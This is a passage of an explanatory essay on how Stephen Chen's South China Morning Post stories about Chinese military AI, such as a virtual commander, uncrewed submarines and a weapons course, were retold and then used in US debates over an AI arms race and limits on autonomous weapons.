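# Stephen Chen's reporting in the debates over a US–China AI arms race and autonomous weapons

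## Who Stephen Chen is and how his military AI stories are made

Stephen Chen is the science news editor of the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, where he has worked since 2006. He covers large Chinese research projects, many of them military. In the profile at the top of his article feed (2026), the SCMP credits him with many exclusives, "some highly controversial or shrouded in secrecy". Between November 2025 and April 2026, he wrote about a drone that hit a human-sized target 100 metres away with all 20 rifle rounds it fired, a compact driver for a microwave weapon, and an autonomous refuelling test between two drones. The refuelling story ran under a headline about drone swarms reaching the US homeland. Military AI is only part of his work, and in the same months he also covered a gold discovery in Xinjiang and an AI system that guides tunnel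 builders in Hubei.

The SCMP matters to foreign readers because they have few alternatives. *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, from the China newsletter Pekingnology, criticizes the paper's science stories but still calls the SCMP "the most essential global source for news on China today". Mainland China has no strong English-language news outlet for an international audience. Western newspapers treat China as one foreign story among many, and Beijing keeps many correspondents out through visa restrictions, a response to the first Trump administration's expulsion of Chinese journalists. An analyst who does not read Chinese is unlikely to hear about an article in a Chinese engineering journal except through the SCMP.

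### Two debates and their vocabulary

Readers abroad can use these stories in two arguments. The first is about whether the United States must adopt military AI faster because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party, is doing so. The second is about whether states should agree on international rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States disagree on the exact definition. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Much of that discussion is about human control, the requirement that people rather than machines decide whether to use force, and there is also disagreement about how much control is enough.

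Both debates draw on the idea of an AI arms race, the claim that rival states are speeding up military AI because each fears the other's progress. A mistaken report of a Chinese breakthrough could cause as much fear as a correct one, so the accuracy of a newspaper's science reporting can affect arms policy.

"Intelligentized warfare", a Chinese term that comes up constantly, is the PLA's name for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and planning. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the PLA has published no official guidance on what the concept involves and deliberately keeps the definition vague. Outsiders therefore work from the thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles that Chinese strategists and defence academics publish.

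"Military-civil fusion" is China's policy of drawing on civilian universities and private companies for military technology. CSET's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* (2025) links the policy directly to the PLA's adoption of AI. Because of this policy, readers cannot tell from a civilian university's name on the title page whether a paper has a military purpose.

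### From a journal to a policy argument

A typical story of this kind travels in four steps, and something can drop out at each.

1. **Researchers publish a paper in a Chinese-language journal.** It may describe a design, a simulation, a laboratory test or a field trial, and the authors naturally present their own work in a good light. Most such papers sit in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a subscription database that users have to search in Chinese. Even a careful reader of the paper does not learn whether the PLA ever paid for the thing or built it.
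2. **The SCMP turns the paper into a short English news story.** The reporter chooses which findings to lead with and adds context, often a comparison with the United States. The paper's title, method and caveats may all go. As Pekingnology points out, the SCMP does not link to outside sources in its online articles, so a reader who wants to check has to start from a translated journal name and the lead author's name.
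3. **Other outlets rewrite the SCMP story.** Their writers have usually not seen the paper. They shorten, and what they shorten tends to be the qualifications.
4. **Someone uses the story, or a rewrite of it, in an argument about policy.** By then it may have shrunk to a clause about what China "has".

The last step is clearest in a story unrelated to AI. In March 2025 the SCMP reported that China had "unveiled" a deep-sea cable cutter. Bloomberg, CNN and two think tanks, MERICS in Berlin and the Lowy Institute in Sydney, picked up the report. A Lowy scholar took the "very public unveiling" as a sign that Beijing was sending a strategic message. But the paper describing the cutter had been in a subscription database for about a month before the SCMP wrote about it, so the publicity the scholar attributed to Beijing came from the newspaper.

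### The AI commander

In June 2024 Chen reported on a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College of the PLA's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. The university is the PLA's highest academic institution and trains its most senior officers, according to the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Chen wrote that the software held "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, and was learning fast. His only source for the project was a paper by a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing. Chen also wrote that the Party "commands the gun" and that only its Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. Drones and robotic dogs at the front are gaining more freedom to fire, he wrote, but command at headquarters "remains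 firmly in human hands".

Casawi's *World's first AI military commander developed and confined in a Chinese lab*, a lightly reworded repost of the article, keeps its explanation of why an AI commander would be useful. The PLA runs simulations to test its plans for a conflict over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. Unexpected events come up in these simulations, and someone has to decide how to respond. Senior commanders are too few and too busy to take part in hundreds of runs, so the software stands in for them.

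It is supposed to decide roughly as an experienced officer would under pressure. It searches its memory for a similar situation, adapts what worked there and accepts a plan that is good enough, without comparing every option. The designers can adjust its personality. They also capped its knowledge base to imitate human forgetting, so it discards some of what it has learned when its memory is full.

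*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) is very probably the source paper, and an English abstract is easy to find. Its lead author and the term "virtual commander" match Chen's account. The journal nearly matches too, since the paper appeared in *Command Control and Simulation* and the SCMP printed "Common Control & Simulation". Chen placed publication in May 2024, but the library record gives February 2025. Online publication nine months before the paper appeared in an issue would explain the difference. The record also links to a PDF on the journal's own site, so the language and the misprinted name are bigger obstacles for a foreign reader here than CNKI's paywall.

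In that abstract, Jia and colleagues describe a modest piece of engineering. They define the virtual commander's role, construct a framework for its decisions, and design three models within that framework, for thinking, behaviour and the simulation. They base these on the theory of "natural decision-making", presumably what psychologists usually call naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people choose quickly by recognising a familiar pattern. They mention no war-game results, no learning curve and no world first. An abstract can leave out a trial that the full paper contains, so none of this contradicts Chen. But the abstract doesn't support the most striking part of his story, that a machine is already in supreme command and improving fast.

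The paper's claim changed as it was reported. The paper describes its design as a "feasible solution" to a bottleneck, the difficulty of running simulations with no human player. In Chen's version, the team offers a "viable" solution to a "growing conundrum", that military AI holds both potential and risk. The first problem is about staffing a simulator, while the second is close to the central question of AI safety. Hawkins (2024), in *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander*, written for the consumer technology site BGR, went further, telling readers that, if the reports were right, using AI in the military is itself a very "viable" solution.

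The word "cage" in the headline may also mislead, because it suggests that the scientists built something dangerous and then locked it up. The abstract describes the virtual commander as part of a simulation, so it has no real troops to command, and keeping it in the laboratory takes no special restraint. The phrase "human-out-of-the-loop" may mislead in a similar way. In the autonomous weapons debate it refers to a weapon attacking with nobody able to intervene, but here it means that a war game can run without a human commander present.

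### What the retellings changed

BGR published its version on 18 June 2024. Hawkins still reported that China forbids AI to lead its forces and that the system stays in the lab, but the headline no longer mentioned a cage and added the phrase "the world has ever seen" to describe the commander. He also wrote that the AI "has been learning at an exponential rate", while Chen had written only that it was learning and growing fast. In his next sentence, Hawkins regretted that the paper was available only in a Chinese-language journal, and he repeated the SCMP's misprint of the journal's name.

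EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* repeats the same misprint, which is good evidence that the defence news site got its material from the SCMP, although it never names the newspaper. More seriously, it changes who is speaking. In Chen's article, the reporter himself explains that under Chinese policy the Party commands the gun and command stays in human hands. The EurAsian Times attributes both points to the researchers. Anyone citing that version in Geneva would think that PLA engineers had written a commitment to human command into a peer-reviewed paper, which may be true but is not something Chen reported.

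Other outlets went further than the reposted article in describing the role of the two generals. The article uses Peng Dehuai, a risk-taker in the Korean War, and the cautious Lin Biao to illustrate how much commanders differ, and the researchers claim only that they can fine-tune the software's personality. The EurAsian Times says the software "mimics the combat styles" of such men. Digital Watch's *Chinese scientists develop world's first AI military commander* says it has been programmed to show their weaknesses.

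The fourth step is an item on Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy. It repeats the phrase "exponential rate", describes the virtual commander as part of an "AI arms race" between China and the United States, and concludes that international rule-making is becoming increasingly difficult as a result. The item is a short news brief, and no one has shown that any government acted on it. Still, its policy conclusion rests partly on a simulator component whose designers report no results in their abstract.

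News sites can rewrite SCMP stories without exaggerating them. *China Develops AI Commander for Military Simulations* (2024), from the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, kept "simulations" in the headline, linked to the SCMP and added no claims about the system's capabilities.

### One story, two readings

The AI commander story could alarm readers who already worry about falling behind. According to the article, no other country has publicly reported giving AI such a senior role in military research; the US Army's equivalent is only a "virtual staff" that advises a human commander. With an AI commander, the PLA could cheaply rehearse a Taiwan campaign far more often than its generals' schedules allow.

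A reader who wants limits on military AI can also cite this article. It reports that China bars AI from command and that the researchers confined their system to a laboratory, and it ends by mentioning talks among Chinese, American and Russian officials on rules, including a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons. But the article is weaker evidence of Chinese restraint than it seems, because restricting software built only to play war games doesn't show whether the PLA would hold back with software that could do more.

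Other sources offer better evidence than Chen's stories for both readings. For the first, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the PLA was seeking AI in every domain, including systems to help commanders make decisions. These requests are much stronger evidence than journal articles because they show what the PLA wants to buy.

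Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the PLA's official newspaper by keyword and found 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly give the human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the rise reflects the newspaper's growing interest in the subject, but the insistence on human command has at least kept pace. Lim reads it as a position the PLA has committed itself to, whether or not it sincerely believes it, and argues that Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers is straining that commitment.

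Analysts who follow the PLA do not settle the matter either. In Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), one analyst describes China's public position as "considerably more cautious" than Western coverage commonly assumes, and another thinks China may already lead in AI for drone swarms. Nouwens (2025) argues in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has built AI into its forces, because the systematic data do not exist. Without such data, readers can take a single vivid paper, once it is in English, as showing more than its authors claimed.

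## The case for faster US military use of AI

The argument that the United States should adopt military AI faster begins with what China's leaders have told their forces to do, and does not depend on any particular Chinese weapon existing. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Party Congress that the PLA must speed up intelligentization, and the 14th Five-Year Plan later repeated the instruction. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Military-civil fusion makes the intent more credible by adding civilian talent.

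Supporters also argue that if Washington waits for proof that a Chinese system is in service, it will start its response years late. The PLA hides its most sensitive work, and armed forces need years to buy a system, test it and train people to use it. Supporters would rather risk wasting money on a false alarm than risk losing a war over Taiwan by starting late.

The best-known argument for faster US military use of AI is the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and they wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. One reason they gave was that people cannot react fast enough to machine-directed drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks, and so need AI to defend themselves.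 The commissioners also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would honour one.

Recent versions of this argument are narrower. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Horowitz (2026) expects the US and China to pursue much the same undersea technologies over the next 10 to 15 years. He thinks China could easily field them first because it has fewer industrial constraints and is more willing to deploy imperfect equipment, while the US Navy has been slow to adopt uncrewed vessels.

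In CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul argue that even if American companies have the best AI models, the US military will not necessarily be better at using them. They want the Pentagon to reform how it buys technology and to experiment more quickly.

### Chen's submarine stories

Chen wrote two stories in 2018 that fit this argument closely. *China's plan to use artificial intelligence to boost the thinking skills*, published in the South China Morning Post in February, reported that China was working on an AI system to advise its nuclear submarine commanders. The system would help interpret sonar, flag threats and estimate the risks of a manoeuvre, and it might suggest moves the captain had not considered.

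His main source was an unnamed senior scientist on the programme, and he cited no paper or test. The scientist described an unfinished project and compared fitting the software into a submarine's computers to "putting an elephant into a shoebox". The navy had no plan to cut crews, and people would remain in every critical post.

The story also includes the American argument for faster adoption. Chen quoted Joe Marino, the chief executive of a US Navy contractor, as evidence of a widening technology gap. Marino had written on his company's website that American captains would face better-informed opponents unless the navy matched foreign advances. He was warning about what could happen and gave no information about Chinese submarines, so an American who cites the story as proof of a gap is partly citing an American contractor's opinion.

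Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined the story that month in Defense One's *Chinese Sub Commanders May Get AI Help for Decision-Making* (2018) but could not verify it. It suggested to her that Beijing wanted the story noticed, perhaps as a deterrent or as "technological propaganda", because a researcher on a sensitive programme had talked to the SCMP, which the Chinese company Alibaba owned. She concluded more broadly that the PLA wants AI to help it make better decisions than its opponents. She based this on the work of PLA strategists and an article by the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, so it does not depend on the submarine story being true.

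In July, Chen's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era* reported that China was developing large, fairly cheap uncrewed submarines for reconnaissance, minelaying and suicide attacks, with deployment expected in the early 2020s. Lin Yang of the Shenyang Institute of Automation told Chen on the record, "Yes, we are doing it," a remark repeated in *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge 'strategic advantage'* (2018). Lin ran the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop new military underwater robots by 2021, according to Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* (2018). CSET's *Leviathan Wakes* names his institute as one of three that form the backbone of China's work on autonomous undersea vehicles.

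Chen's account is unclear about human control. The researchers told him that the submarines could complete missions without human intervention, but also that commanders would make the final decision to attack. Asia Times quotes another passage from the story, in which the submarines "make decisions constantly on their own" and can even ram a valuable target. Both could be true if commanders choose the target before the submarines leave port, but the researchers don't seem to have explained this.

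Two days after the story appeared, the Global Times, a state newspaper in Beijing, quoted an unnamed naval expert as saying that such a craft was "still far from actual deployment", even if it had reached the experimental stage. Asia Times attributed the rebuke to the Chinese military, although it quoted only the Global Times.

American commentators used the story with some care. Kania told Defense One that accounts like this "should be assessed critically but taken seriously". The National Interest's *We've Got the Details on China's Submarine Drones* explained what China might do with many cheap submarines in nearby waters and remarked on the PLA's sudden openness. That article depends on Chen's reporting because his story is its subject, but Kania's point that the PLA sees a chance to weaken American undersea dominance doesn't depend on it.

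The July story now looks right about the direction of China's work but too early in its date. China unveiled a small surveillance craft, the HSU-001, in 2019, and paraded two much larger types in September 2025. Horowitz told the commission that by that autumn China was testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea. The largest American equivalent, the Orca, is 26 metres long. Supporters of faster adoption can fairly point out that the craft are real. But China was still testing the biggest ones several years after the date Chen's sources gave, so the United States had longer to respond than the story implied.

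Horowitz bases his account of these vessels on the parade, trade publications and the work of H. I. Sutton, an independent naval analyst. The Chen cited in his notes on the parade is Chen Chuaren of *Asian Military Review*, not Stephen Chen. The argument about undersea drones therefore no longer depends on the 2018 story.

Elsewhere in the testimony, Horowitz does use the kind of material Chen works from, though his main argument does not depend on it. As an example of Chinese progress in quantum sensing, he cites a report about one paper in a Chinese instruments journal, which describes a drone-mounted sensor for detecting submarines. He adds that the method would require a huge network of sensors.

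Chen returned to the subject in 2021, this time with a published paper as his source. His article *China reveals secret programme of unmanned drone submarines dating back to 1990s* described a field test in which an underwater drone recognised a mock submarine and hit it with a torpedo, without human instruction. If the account is accurate, China kept the programme secret for decades, which illustrates well why supporters don't want to wait for proof. But Chen also wrote the earlier stories, so this one can't independently support them.

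### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA's contracts show what it has agreed to buy. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They selected the notices using keyword searches and a language model, and a person resolved disagreements between the two.

The notices offer some support for the claim about civilian talent. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership, and these companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did. Civilian universities also won work with clear military uses, such as Beijing University of Technology's contract for a prototype that helps swarms of uncrewed vehicles navigate together. But 11 of the top 15 winners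 came from the traditional defence sector. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused any of this, and they suspect that many of the "private" companies have undisclosed ties to the state.

The sums are small compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that list a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The "AI-related" label is also broad, covering virtual reality and data collection as well as autonomous vehicles. But purchases are growing. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of a fifth, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 per cent. The data exclude classified contracts, so the true total is almost certainly larger.

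For the *Wish List*, CSET researchers studied the PLA's requests rather than the contracts that follow them, and gathered more than 9,000. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines. The PLA also wants AI to support decisions because it doubts its officers' judgement, which makes both the AI commander and the submarine adviser plausible as research aims.

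Most of these requests had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The documents have since disappeared from the internet, and CSET does not cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading of them.

In October 2025, Reuters journalists reported a similar pattern after reviewing hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. They described a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that uses AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. They also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The manufacturer and the researchers were describing their own products, so their claims are open to the same doubts as the papers behind Chen's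 stories. But Reuters found the same pattern across several kinds of record.

### From a contract to a working weapon

None of this shows that the PLA has working AI weapons in its units. Probasco and her colleagues say they cannot tell from the requests whether anyone produced a workable system or whether the PLA adopted it. They suspect the PLA expected many of the projects to fail.

For the *Roadblocks* study, Sam Bresnick read 130 articles by Chinese experts from CNKI and concentrated on 59 from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. Several worried about data because China has not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises are milder than combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that the navy still records some of its data on paper. Others wrote that nobody can test an autonomous weapon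 in every situation it might encounter, and that the PLA lacks common testing standards.

Some of the obstacles apply to the submarines Chen reported on. Radio and data links work so badly underwater that long-range control is difficult or impossible, and some authors considered China's underwater sensors inadequate. Poor communications are a reason to give a submarine more autonomy, but they also make it harder for commanders to keep the final decision to attack.

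These articles have weaknesses as evidence too. Many of the authors work outside the PLA and may not know its best technology, and those who do know it are unlikely to publish it. Chinese engineers who want research money, like American contractors, also have a reason to describe their country as behind. The articles also predate the PLA's requests for DeepSeek's language models. Those models may have eased some of the data-handling problems, but they can't do much about how poorly radio signals travel through seawater.

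Newer evidence still suggests a gap between China's plans and its equipment. Its "Transparent Ocean" programme is meant to link sensors from the seabed to space and use AI to combine their data and track American submarines. Horowitz considers it a clear threat over time, but judges that it is still in the research and prototype stage. He also thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating underwater is hard.

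The sources disagree about how cautious the PLA will be. Horowitz expects it to deploy imperfect undersea systems, as it has done with anti-ship missiles. Many of the authors Bresnick read distrust AI that people cannot explain or control, and fear that it could start or escalate a war. Bresnick says this contradicts some American discussions of Chinese views, such as the National Security Commission's report. Past missile purchases and journal articles cannot show what PLA commanders will decide about AI.

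The case for moving faster requires only a serious Chinese effort and a slow American response, so this uncertainty weakens it less than it would weaken a claim that China is already ahead. The purchasing records are good evidence of the effort. They justify quick, cheap American experiments and work on hiding submarines from better sensors. They do not justify shorter testing, because fielding an unreliable weapon sooner does not make it more useful. Treating Chinese secrecy as a reason to hurry is also dangerous, because a lack of evidence could then never count against the argument. Probasco and her colleagues want the Pentagon to move faster and Washington to keep talking to Beijing about AI that advises commanders, though they think binding commitments are unlikely.

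## The case for limits on autonomous weapons

Evidence that China is working hard on military AI can also support the case for restraint. If both powers are building weapons that choose their own targets, each may be safer under rules that bind the other. Chen gave this argument some coverage in November 2018, when he reported on a university course and quoted two outsiders who disliked the course.

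### A course in intelligent weapons

Chen reported in *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'* that the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of China's top weapons research institutes, had picked 31 students from more than 5,000 candidates. The 27 boys and four girls, all 18 or younger, were starting a four-year "experimental programme for intelligent weapons systems".

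Business Insider's version of the article, under the milder headline *China is recruiting its brightest high schoolers to build AI bots*, describes the course. Each student has two mentors, one from a university and one from the defence industry. After a first semester of classes, the students choose a speciality such as electronics or overall weapon design and start work in a defence laboratory. The institute expected them to do PhDs and then lead China's AI weapons programme.

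Chen had better sources for this story than for his February story on the submarine adviser. He used the institute's website, its brochure and an official statement on the launch, which took place at the headquarters of the arms maker Norinco. His one anonymous source was a professor who had helped screen the candidates. The professor wanted creative thinking, "willingness to fight" and patriotism, and said a passion for developing new weapons was "a must".

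Eleonore Pauwels, who studied emerging technologies at the United Nations University in New York, told Chen that no other university had a programme meant to make young people think about, design and deploy military AI. She said similar American programmes employed established scientists. She also imagined students combining AI with genetics to build weapons against specific populations.

Her claim of a world first holds only if limited to undergraduates. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) report in *State of AI*, written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, that the first university graduates arrived at Era, a new Russian town for military research, in August 2018 to study military robotics and AI. The genetic weapons were her own speculation, since nothing Chen reported about the course involved biology.

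Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the course "a very bad idea". He said nobody should ever let machines decide to kill people, because such weapons quickly become weapons of mass destruction and make war more likely. He hoped the students would begin by watching *Slaughterbots*. The SCMP illustrated the article with a frame from the film.

*Slaughterbots* is a seven-minute fictional film from 2017 in which swarms of cheap drones use facial recognition to find and kill people. Russell made it with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, to persuade governments to ban such weapons before anyone builds them. Diplomats saw it at a CCW meeting in Geneva. Although the SCMP's caption calls it an "arms-control advocacy video", the picture puts a fictional attack at the top of a report about first-year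 students.

### What the institute announced

The headline has "killer bots" in quotation marks, although nobody in the article uses the phrase. The institute announced a course in intelligent weapons, a much wider category. It could include a missile better at telling a tank from a lorry, or a drone that navigates without satellite signals, with a person still deciding whether to fire. In the material Chen quoted, the institute did not promise weapons that kill without a human decision.

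Beijing Institute of Technology's *普通高等学校本科专业设置申请表* (2019), an application to open a degree in intelligent unmanned systems, says that the institute started an experimental class in the subject in 2018. The institute's *多学科交叉融合的兵器类工程人才培养模式探索与实践* (2020), a report on reforming weapons degrees, calls the class "intelligent electromechanical systems" and says that it would supply talent for defence and military-civil fusion. This is probably the course Chen wrote about, though neither document uses the name he gave it. The institute may have wanted a less alarming title after the foreign coverage, or it may just have used different names for different readers.

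The degree is plainly military. The Beijing Institute of Technology filed it under weapons and expected 28 of its 30 graduates a year to join five state-owned defence groups, with ten going to Norinco. The courses include flight mechanics, navigation and guidance, automatic recognition, and the control of many machines working together. An engineer would need these skills to build an autonomous weapon, but also the surveying and rescue robots the application mentions. The only biology is a 16-hour introductory class, so Pauwels's genetic weapons seem a remote prospect.

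Russell's complaint is better supported. Graduates must be able to recognise the legal, ethical and moral problems that unmanned systems may cause, but the course list has no class on the law of war or the ethics of these systems. The closest is a compulsory class on ideology, morality and law.

The anonymous professor's remarks sound less startling beside Beijing Institute of Technology's *多学科交叉融合的国防拔尖人才培养模式改革与实践* (2022), an application for a national teaching award. In it, staff openly list the traits they want in defence students, including a taste for risk, patience with loneliness and a readiness to serve. They also report that the share of the institute's weapons graduates who went into defence work rose from 64 per cent in 2010 to 85 per cent in 2018.

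### Who used the story

The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran the article on 8 November under its original headline, *China's brightest children are being recruited to develop AI 'killer bots'* (2018). The next day, The Register published a version for technology readers, *Chinese teen braniacs are being trained to build new AI weapons* (2018). It credited the SCMP and dropped the phrase "killer bots", but it also dropped the two critics, Pauwels and Russell. It replaced them with a summary of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a remark that China was "quickly narrowing the gap", which left the story only about competition.

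War Resisters' International, a pacifist network, copied the Business Insider version onto a website about the militarisation of young people. An advertisement for a booklet on resisting military recruitment appears below the article, so the network probably cared about the students' age at least as much as about the weapons.

PAX, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, seems not to have used Chen's story in two reports where it would have been relevant. Slijper and colleagues published their survey of military AI five months after the story appeared, and their notes on China cite nothing by Chen. They cite the SCMP twice, both times for a feature by Pablo Robles. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020) examines universities that might contribute to autonomous weapons, which was also the subject of Chen's story. It discusses Tsinghua University and Harbin Engineering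 University, among others, but doesn't mention the Beijing course.

### Why rivals might accept limits

PAX's argument starts from an arms race that no treaty restrains, and it does not depend on the Beijing course. If the two sides keep pace, neither gains an advantage, but both end up with weapons that they had little time to think about and that act faster than their commanders can. Slijper and colleagues add that nobody knows how two opposing systems would react to each other. Two groups of drones could start a battle over a misreading before anyone at headquarters knew about it.

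A shared limit would reduce that danger and leave the balance between the two powers roughly unchanged. Proof of a Chinese programme is therefore not an argument against a treaty. The United States would gain little from a limit on weapons that China had no interest in building.

Beck and colleagues also worry that criminals and terrorists could eventually obtain autonomous drones, which, unlike nuclear bombs, do not require materials that are hard to get. They quote Russell, who points out that a handful of people could launch an almost unlimited number of these weapons because nobody has to supervise each one.

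In April 2018 the American delegation in Geneva called negotiations on any legal or political instrument premature, and argued that autonomy could help armed forces spare civilians. This is a serious reply to campaigners who say that machines cannot follow the laws of war, because a sensor may well identify a target more reliably than a frightened soldier.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces do. On their view, better engineering makes the problem worse, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers will find it easier to start wars, and more wars could mean more deaths even if each war kills fewer people.

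### The problem of cheating

China might sign a treaty and then break it, which is one reason the US National Security Commission on AI gave for opposing a ban. Autonomy is unusually easy to hide. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a person's permission to attack. The difference may be a software setting that the drone's owner can change after the inspectors leave. As Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, governments and manufacturers are already vague about whether weapons now in service have attacked without human oversight.

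Beck and colleagues see biological weapons as an encouraging precedent. The United States renounced them after scientists lobbied Presidents Johnson and Nixon, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed. But that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. A treaty can still be worth having if countries gain little by cheating. That may be true of biological weapons, which are hard to use without endangering one's own side, but it is less obviously true of drones.

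Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer partial answers on verification. They want states to disclose broadly what their autonomous weapons can do and where they deploy them, and to let watchdogs into the command centres. Rivals would have to believe the disclosures, so disclosure would do more to build confidence than to detect cheating. The researchers also want armies to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines. Outsiders could observe this more easily than they could inspect code, but armies would lose much of the safety for their own soldiers that makes the weapons attractive. The researchers consider restrictions on AI chips and software futile, and think the time for a complete ban is passing.

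Some rules need less policing because each side has its own reasons to follow them. Neither government wants software to start a nuclear war, so both can promise to keep AI out of nuclear command while giving up little. It is much harder for them to agree on rules that would make their forces less effective in a war, such as a ban on drones that keep choosing targets after the enemy has jammed their radio link.

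Scientists can also refuse to take part. In 2018 more than 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a joint laboratory with an arms company, until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons. A boycott would probably achieve less at the Beijing Institute of Technology, because supplying the arms industry is part of that university's purpose.

### What China says it would ban

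Asked about the Beijing course, China's foreign ministry said that it knew of the possible problems with lethal autonomous weapons and supported international work on preventing them. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats had told the CCW that they wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Slijper and colleagues report that the diplomats stressed that the ban should not cover development. In its position paper, China warned that such weapons would make wars cheaper and more frequent, but opposed any prejudgement that might "impede the development of AI technology".

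Under such a rule, China could design, test and stockpile these weapons, and other states might discover a breach only after an attack. Definitions also vary, as Kania (2020) observed in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, and China's was very narrow. Its position paper described a weapon that operates without human control from start to finish and that nobody can switch off once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A ban using this definition would leave most of the weapons in the campaigners' reports legal and allow the Beijing course to continue unchanged.

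China's offer may have been cynical, or China may have wanted talks without falling behind while they dragged on. Because the United States refused to negotiate at all, and Russia was trying to halve the ten days of meetings proposed for 2019, China could look cooperative while giving up little.

In the articles that Lim collected from the PLA's official newspaper, human command now means that AI may sort data and draft options, but only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. The writers also accept that commanders may delegate limited autonomy to machines if they keep the power to intervene. Under that rule, a drone could choose its own target as long as an officer had authorised the mission and could call it back. The articles cannot show how the PLA programs its weapons.

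### Talks in 2026

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in a lecture in Beijing in mid-2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Yang (2026) reported the lecture for the SCMP in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. Geiss thought countries broadly agreed on three principles: humanitarian law applies to AI weapons, people must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command. He suggested that Washington and Beijing discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. A moratorium would help with the problem of cheating only if the scientists could find thresholds that outsiders can observe.

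At a Beijing security forum in September, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, called for more dialogue, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026). Axios reported that after a summit that month, the US government announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while in the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no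 written statement released after the talks included this.

Even if both leaders meant it, "involved" sets a weak requirement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe human operators who press a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why, and such an operator would satisfy Bessent's version of the agreement.

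## How accurate the stories are, and whether errors change policy

Neither the case for speed nor the case for limits depends on Chen's stories, but inaccurate stories could still do harm if policymakers believed them. The best-documented error in the SCMP's military AI coverage is in a January 2024 story about the Chinese technology company Baidu.

### Three prompts and a share price

On Friday 12 January the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. According to the amended version, *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*, the military AI turned sensor data and front-line reports into words or pictures, sent them to the chatbots and wrote its own follow-up prompts, with no human involvement. The chatbots then "successfully predicted" the next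 American move in a simulated invasion of Libya. Chen's authorship is unconfirmed, so the story is evidence about the newspaper's coverage rather than about him.

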